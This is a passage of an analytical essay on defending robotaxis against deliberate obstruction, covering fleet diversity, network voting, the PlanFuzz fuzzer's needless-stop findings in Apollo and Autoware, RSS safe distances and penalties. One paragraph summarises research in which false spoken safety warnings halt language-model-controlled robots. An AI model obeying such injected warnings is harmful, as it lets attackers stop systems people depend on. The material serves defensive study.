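How much an attacker learns from a changing defence is easier to measure in a power grid than on the road. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (October 2026), Xiao and Weng simulated attackers who send false meter readings to a grid's control room. The control room's checks don't catch false readings that fit the way the grid works. The operator can slightly change the electrical properties of some power lines, so that readings based on the old properties no longer fit.

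The attackers trained a neural network on past readings and used it to create false readings. The checks caught fewer of these when the attackers had more data. Detection fell fastest when the operator used an existing method that calculates a single plan for each set of conditions, because similar conditions produced similar plans. Xiao and Weng's method produces five candidate plans. Always choosing the best of them slowed the decline, and choosing at random among the workable ones kept detection substantially higher.

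The last comparison is the most informative for fleet diversity. Both policies drew on the same five candidates, so the difference in results came from how each policy chose among them. An operator that has several good plans but always uses its favourite loses much of the benefit of having them.

This evidence comes only from simulations in another field. The attackers were hackers with access to meter data, and Xiao and Weng leave attackers who learn to recognise recurring plans to future work. Someone trying to trap robotaxis could probably learn to recognise such plans, since they can watch the same car at the same junction. Xiao and Weng also cite earlier research suggesting that a grid operator could change its settings every hour. The operator can calculate in advance how each change will affect the flow of electricity, but nobody can calculate how a new driving rule will work on every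 street in a city.

### Several networks in one car

Song and colleagues' design also has the networks in a car vote. In a preliminary experiment, they trained 20 networks separately and showed them pictures designed to fool a different network. The 20 disagreed about 51% of the pictures, which would have alerted the car to a possible attack. They agreed on the other 49%, and in 99.5% of those cases none was fooled. When a picture did fool some of the networks, they tended to give different wrong answers, so a majority vote could usually still give the right one.

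Running 20 networks takes time, and a moving car has little to spare. Song and colleagues reduced the delay by running the networks one after another and stopping once enough of them agreed, which was up to five times faster than running them all.

The car also needs a way to respond when its networks disagree. In one version of the design, it asks the driver, but a robotaxi has no driver. It could follow the majority and carry on, which is risky if the majority is wrong, or it could slow down or stop while it contacts remote assistance. An attacker who wanted to stop the car would then only have to make its networks disagree, rather than fool most of them.

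A car with only two sensing systems can't use a majority vote to decide which is right when they disagree. The TIGARS researchers worked with a converted golf cart that measured distances with lidar and a stereo camera. Its designers had it rely mainly on the lidar and use the camera as a check. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this weakens the benefit of having two systems, since the camera can show that the lidar might be wrong but can't confirm it.

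Using different kinds of sensor still makes sense, because identical backups can fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. Camera and lidar have different weaknesses, so an attack or bad weather is less likely to make both fail.

### Testing, approving and repairing variants

It is very hard to prove that even one driving system is safe. Bloomfield and colleagues quote an estimate that a company would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate the safety of its cars in terms of deaths and injuries. Evidence about one variant applies to another only to the extent that they are alike. The variants that protect a fleet best, because they share the fewest weaknesses, therefore need the most separate testing.

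A regulator would have to decide whether to approve each variant or the method that produces them. Assessing evidence on each variant is manageable for four, but if all 4,488 cars in the November recalls had made 20 networks each, there would have been almost 90,000 to assess. If the regulator approved the method instead, it could set a minimum accuracy for the networks. Song and colleagues expect a manufacturer to control the process in roughly this way, with each car putting a new network into service once it reaches the required score.

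But a good average score can hide new mistakes. The TIGARS researchers trained a network to recognise attacks in computer traffic and then retrained it with more data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. At 99% accuracy it would make about 1,700 errors, so nearly half would be new. A car that retrained itself overnight might similarly recognise more signs than before but misread one it had read correctly every day for a year.

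Retraining can also weaken the protection that one system gives another. Suppose a car's camera software reliably spots a kind of obstacle that its lidar misses. If retraining improves the camera software on average but makes it worse at spotting that obstacle, the two systems then share a weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues raise this possibility but do not study it.

Running more variants also gives the operator less experience with each. Suppose that a dangerous situation comes up on average once in every five million trips. Waymo made 15 million trips in 2025. Over that many trips, a fleet running one program would meet the situation about three times, with a 5% chance of never meeting it. If the trips were divided equally among four variants, each variant would have a 47% chance of never meeting it. When one variant handled a situation badly, the operator could test the others on it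 in simulation, but would first have to check that the simulation reproduced the problem.

Repairs would also take longer. If four variants shared the flaw behind the June recall but contained different code, Waymo would have had to write and test four updates. In the meantime, anyone who knew about the flaw could have looked for cars that had not yet been updated. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that diversity can make a system more complex and give attackers more places to attack.

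Running several variants would help the operator if the flaw affected only one of them. In November Waymo could have taken about 1,100 cars off the freeway and left the rest in service, provided it could show that the others didn't have the same problem. California's regulator might not have accepted that while Waymo cars were still driving into roadworks.

Operators can get some of this benefit without maintaining permanent variants by installing each update on part of the fleet first. A serious flaw in the new version will probably show up while most cars still run the old one. Waymo's June update took 13 days to reach every driverless car, so its fleet must have run both versions for a while. A staged rollout wouldn't confuse an attacker for long, and it protects only against flaws that the update introduces.

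### Unequal safety

Passengers and pedestrians don't choose which variant they encounter. Suppose the best of four equally common variants crashes once in ten million miles and each of the others once in eight million. The fleet will have about 19% more crashes than if every car ran the best variant. The operator would need more than a billion miles on each variant to be reasonably sure which was safest, so it might run the worse ones for years without knowing.

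Once the company knows which variants are less safe, it can hardly justify keeping them. It would be exposing some people to a greater risk of a crash to make attacks less likely, when attacks on robotaxis have so far been rare and have mostly caused delay and mess. An injured passenger's lawyer would surely ask why the company had used software it knew was less safe. The obvious response is to withdraw the worse variants or improve them by copying the best one, but either would bring the fleet closer to a monoculture.

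The variants that remain under this pressure will mostly be equally safe or nearly so, and an operator can keep those indefinitely. Cars might wait in different places, for example, or pause for slightly different times.

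## Defences that work when the behaviour is known

Varying how long cars pause helps only against people who gain from knowing the pause. An operator can instead make that knowledge less useful. This is what Kerckhoffs's principle recommends: assume that everybody already knows when the car stops, then remove the stops it doesn't need and limit the harm from the rest. (A car that always put its passengers first would also give a malicious pedestrian nothing to exploit, but it would sometimes do more harm.)

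Engineers can teach a car not to stop for a cardboard box on the pavement without endangering anyone in the road, but they have to find such mistakes first.

### How PlanFuzz finds needless stops

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes PlanFuzz, a program that searches for these mistakes. It looks for scenes in which a planner stops, or gives up a necessary turn or lane change, although the way is clear. PlanFuzz is a fuzzer, a testing tool that runs software on many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail.

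Wan and colleagues defined "clear" with "planning invariants" for eight driving situations, such as following a lane, passing a stop sign and parking. Each invariant limits what the tool may add to a scene and states what the car should still do. When the car is following a lane, for example, any stationary object must lie wholly outside the lane, and any pedestrian must stay off the road and show no sign of entering. The car should then keep going. The invariant excludes obstacles in the lane because the car is right to stop for them.

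PlanFuzz starts from a normal simulated drive. It adds objects at random, moves any that break the limits, and runs the planner. It keeps the scenes that came closest to causing a needless stop, alters them, and runs the planner again.

The planner's decision is a poor guide to closeness, because it stays at "go" until it suddenly changes to "stop". PlanFuzz therefore examines the checks inside the program that can lead to a stop, and calculates

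distance = Σ(C × D) for direct checks + c × Σ(C × D) for indirect checks

C counts the links in the program between a check and the stop command. D is 1 if the program never reached the check. Otherwise, D depends mainly on the gap between the two numbers in the check, as a share of the largest gap in earlier runs. Indirect checks only change values that later checks use, so the constant c gives them less weight.

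One of these checks is in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Version 5.0 kept a margin of 0.4 metres from every stationary object. If objects stood just outside both edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the planner counted only 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres as usable. The car needed 2.11 metres, so it treated the empty lane as blocked and, on a single-lane road, stopped permanently.

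Suppose the largest difference so far between the usable width and the car's width is 0.5 metres. A scene that leaves 0.4 metres to spare has a D of 0.8 for this check, and one that leaves 0.1 metres has a D of 0.2. The car drives on in both, but the lower D lets PlanFuzz rank the narrower scene as closer to a stop.

Wan and colleagues tested three open-source planners, from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware, using 40 simulated drives. They found nine weaknesses, seven of them in both versions of Apollo.

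| **System** | **What the planner reacted to** | **Result** | **Cause** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Objects beside a narrow lane | Permanent stop | Fixed safety margin |
| Apollo | A car following close behind | No lane change | Treated the follower as if it were in the next lane |
| Apollo | An object ahead of a parked vehicle | Permanent stop | Mistook the two for a traffic queue |
| Apollo | Objects off the road while passing a parked vehicle | Permanent stop | Programming error |
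| Apollo | A pedestrian standing near a crossing | Permanent stop | Margin too wide |
| Apollo | A pedestrian walking away from a crossing | Emergency stop, possibly permanent | Misjudged where the person was going |
| Apollo | Parked bicycles near a stop sign | Permanent stop | Counted them as waiting traffic |
| Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop | Fixed safety margin |
| Autoware | Cars in neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop | Fixed safety margin |

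PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each weakness. It took 208 seconds without the distance measure, and a standard fuzzer found none of them in 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favours PlanFuzz, because it used only starting scenes in which the full version had already succeeded.

The researchers also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane between a box and a bin, then ran Autoware's planner on the lidar recording. It planned a stop in every frame. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on simulated sensor data, but the test doesn't show that any commercial robotaxi shares it.

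PlanFuzz needs the source code, which anyone can download for Apollo and Autoware. Keeping the code secret would hinder outsiders searching for weaknesses, but fixing a weakness also protects the car from people who already know about it.

### Which kinds of caution engineers can remove

The programming error is the simplest to fix. When Apollo checked whether objects were blocking its view, it failed to reset some values between objects. A patch should fix this without making the car less cautious.

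Wan and colleagues blame the other eight weaknesses on overcautious margins or overcautious guesses about what others intend. They suggest margins that change with speed and software that recognises suspicious arrangements of objects, but they didn't build or test either.

A variable margin would probably help in the narrow lane. The car fits if the margin on each side is no more than (2.7 − 2.11) / 2, or about 0.29 metres. That margin seems reasonable for passing a cardboard box at walking pace, though not at 50 km/h. The car would lose a few seconds instead of abandoning the trip.

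Deciding how much caution is necessary is harder when people are involved. A car at a stop sign doesn't need to wait for a parked bicycle once it is sure that nobody is riding it. But a pedestrian standing beside a crossing may be about to step out, so the car should wait for him. If he stays where he is, it could eventually creep forward, ready to brake. If he steps into its path, it has to stop, even if he has already done this ten times.

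Removing caution can also leave a car unprepared for real danger. Cuthbertson mentions a Waymo that caused a traffic jam in Austin in 2026 after apparently failing to get past a puddle. In April of that year, another Waymo had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. Both cars needed a better estimate of the water's depth, because software that was simply less cautious about water would have done better in Austin but worse in San Antonio.

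*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in robots that a language model controls. Attackers could halt the robots by sending short false safety warnings through the audio channel. The researchers tested seven defences, all changes to the model's instructions, on four models. Every defence that made the attack less successful also made the robots respond less to real hazards. A robotaxi's planner works differently, so the result may not apply to it. Even so, engineers who fix a needless stop should also check that the car still makes the necessary ones.

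Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing this in *SafePlanner*. They tested Apollo 7.0 for collisions, failure to complete a task, and immobility (staying put long after a normal stop should have ended). In 20,635 simulated tests they found 520 failures and traced them to 15 causes.

Apollo stops a car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it. In one case, the car was at a stop sign when it had to work out a new route. Its front was already over the line, so the software no longer classed the scene as a stop sign. Only the stop-sign routine could remove the wall, so the car stayed there permanently, even though nobody was attacking it.

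The researchers patched four of the causes, and those failures disappeared with no apparent side effects. The four causes they list as fixable account for 186 of the 520 failures, or 36%. This is encouraging evidence that engineers can safely remove some needless stops, but the tests were simulations with only one other vehicle and might not reveal every side effect.

Apollo's driving could also be too risky. In another test, it reliably detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres ahead and should have needed only about 6.5 metres to stop, but it hit the vehicle because it prioritised a smooth ride over hard braking. Making Apollo less cautious in every situation would make this kind of failure worse.

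In *Decictor*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for milder problems by changing traffic scenes in ways that should not have affected Apollo's best path, such as adding cones at a safe distance from it. Starting from six scenes, their tool found an average of 63.9 cases in which Apollo took a worse path, compared with 35.4 for the best existing tool. Weaknesses like these might let an attacker steer a car without stopping it.

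Cautious self-driving cars can also deadlock, with each waiting for another to go first. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for such deadlocks in simulations with two driving systems and produced 188.2 on average, compared with 58.8 for the best alternative tool. A published tie-breaking rule could prevent some of these deadlocks, and it would work better if everyone knew it.

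Companies may be slow to address deadlocks. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods with input from industry, practitioners considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, though they thought testing for them might matter more as fleets grow.

### Published safety distances

Another way to limit caution is to define how much is enough. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a public set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted rules that match the legal duty to take reasonable care, that engineers can prove a car follows, and that don't make the car so defensive that it blocks traffic.

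RSS includes a minimum distance from the car in front. It assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can throughout its response time and then brakes at an agreed minimum rate, while the front car brakes as hard as possible. The distance must still be long enough to prevent a collision:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is its minimum braking rate and B is the front car's greatest braking rate. If d is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

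Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of ρ = 0.5 seconds, an acceleration limit of a = 2 metres per second squared, and braking limits of b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is about 19.3 metres. Anyone who knows the response time and the limits can calculate this distance, as *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out.

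The formula for minimum safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is public, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted manufacturers to settle its parameter values with regulators. RSS doesn't reveal how a planner chooses between actions that satisfy the rules. A company could therefore publish its minimum distances and still keep its preferred routes secret, or vary how long a car waits before setting off.

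A driver who wants to cut in can learn from RSS to expect a gap of at least 19 metres at this speed, but he could also see that from the next lane. If he moves in 10 metres ahead at the same speed, the car is too close and must carry out the RSS "proper response", which here means braking until the distance is safe again. It has to fall back another 9.3 metres, which delays its passengers by about 0.6 seconds. Thirty such cut-ins would delay them by less than 20 seconds.

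A considerate driver could use the formula to avoid making the car brake. If he cuts in at 18 metres per second, the minimum distance falls to about 13.1 metres, because he is pulling away.

The main danger is a driver who cuts in and then brakes hard. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which checks parts of RSS mathematically, describes the safe distance as allowing for worst-case behaviour, but a car that has just cut in may not leave that much room. In the example, a robotaxi that brakes only at the minimum rate might hit the attacker's car. If the robotaxi doesn't accelerate during its response time and can brake as hard as the attacker does, it needs only 7.5 metres and stops in time. The attacker can attempt this without knowing the formula, and knowing it doesn't reduce how hard the robotaxi can brake.

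RSS also helps to settle who is to blame after a crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, explains that under them a car isn't responsible for a collision caused by another vehicle's reckless cut-in. That may help the car's operator in court, but the passengers could still be hurt.

### More assertive driving

In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said it had needed to do this to expand in busy San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

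Passengers have noticed the change. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that the cars hesitate less, pass closer to obstacles and overtake more quickly. One San Francisco rider told the *Journal* that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown after once sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car during a furniture delivery. According to Human Progress' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, she now takes them there without trouble.

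People have also complained of seeing Waymos make illegal U-turns and roll through stop signs, and WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) adds abrupt lane changes. Breaking traffic rules may make a car harder to take advantage of, but it is a bad form of defence.

A pedestrian told the *Journal* that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it at a crossing. The car still let him cross, but it set off sooner afterwards than it would have before. This change saves passengers time without threatening anyone in the car's path. Somebody who refuses to leave the road can still hold it up as easily as before.

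The evidence that assertive driving reduces needless stops is mostly anecdotal. Waymo says its cars prevented injuries to at least 841 people over more than 270 million miles to the end of June 2026. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports the 91% reduction in serious crashes alongside the change in driving style.

These figures compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, not with its own cars before the change. The 270 million miles cover both driving styles, so the total could still look good even if the cars had recently become a little more dangerous. A better test would compare similar streets before and after a software update, counting crashes, long stops and the gaps that other drivers leave when they cut in.

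### Getting a trapped car out

An operator can't prevent a person from stopping a car by standing in front of it, but the operator can try to shorten the stop. The first step is to recognise that the stop is deliberate.

Deliberate obstruction is hard to detect reliably because it is rare. Suppose one stop in 10,000 is caused deliberately, and a detector catches 90% of these but also raises a false alarm at 1% of ordinary stops. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would then be genuine. An alarm could reasonably prompt the car to lock its doors and call for help, but it would not justify driving at somebody.

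An operator can use more evidence than a car has at a single stop. After several incidents with the same Corolla in Denver, Waymo could have programmed its cars to watch for it and turn onto another street before it got in front of them. Even if the driver had guessed this, he would still have had to find another car.

Remote staff are most useful when no person is in the way. If they can see that cones are on an open road with no work behind them, they may be able to guide the car out. But they need good information, because driving past real cones can be dangerous, as Waymo's 13 reported work-zone incidents show.

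Remote help can also fail. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which a Waymo got stuck beside cones that weren't blocking its way. It called remote staff twice, which made things worse, and then needed a roadside crew. The delay lasted more than ten minutes.

Cars would wait longer if many called for help at once. Suppose 50 cars need help at the same moment, five people are on duty, and each case takes three minutes. The cars would wait 13.5 minutes on average, and the last five would wait 27 minutes. An attacker who knew how many staff were on duty could try to overwhelm them, but hiring more staff would reduce the harm whether or not he knew the number.

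The car may also be able to free itself by reversing, turning round or changing lanes. Kim, Han and colleagues found that Apollo bans lane changes near junctions, so a stopped vehicle ahead could hold it there indefinitely. Apollo's documentation describes rerouting after a long wait, but the version they tested could not do this. Engineers could allow a careful lane change after a set time and publish that time.

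The car needs an escape route, though. A car that stops a few metres short of an obstacle has more room to turn than one that pulls right up to it, and a wide street offers more ways out than an alley. In Denver, a Waymo might have been able to back away before the man finished setting out his cones, if the road behind it was clear. Once he was standing behind it, reversing would have been as dangerous as going forward.

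### Evidence and penalties

If a car can't get away, its cameras may still help the police. International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic* reports that Waymo reviews onboard footage and sometimes contacts the police itself. In one case, officers detained two 15-year-olds after Waymo reported underage drinking and the use of toy gel guns in one of its cars. This has worried privacy advocates because the cameras also film passengers and passers-by.

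In July 2026, police arrested a man who had climbed onto a Waymo at a busy Los Angeles junction and pulled pieces off its lidar sensor, and booked him on suspicion of vandalism (*Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). They were responding to a call about a disturbance, and he was still there when they arrived. A person who traps a car and leaves within two minutes is much harder to catch.

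Prosecutors in Denver brought no charges because they saw no damage. A lack of evidence about what happened doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. A passenger, Jeff Hunley, filmed one of the incidents on his phone, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

California's vandalism law also bases the penalty largely on the cost of the damage. This works for broken windscreens but poorly for a trapped car, where the harm is mostly lost time. A law against deliberately trapping an occupied vehicle would cover such cases, but it would need careful wording to exclude pedestrians who are slow to cross and protesters who briefly stand in the road.

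Even then, the penalty would have to be large enough to make up for how rarely police catch anyone. If a prankster would pay $50 for the fun of trapping a car and expects to be caught one time in 20, a fine of less than $1,000 shouldn't deter him. Catching him one time in five would lower that threshold to $250. Reporting every incident promptly, with clear footage, could therefore deter pranksters as much as a much higher fine.

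Some people will carry on despite being prosecuted. CBS News reports that the man San Francisco prosecutors charged in August 2025 over four incidents already had at least one vandalism conviction. Prosecutors said he was on bail or awaiting trial at the time in other felony cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo.
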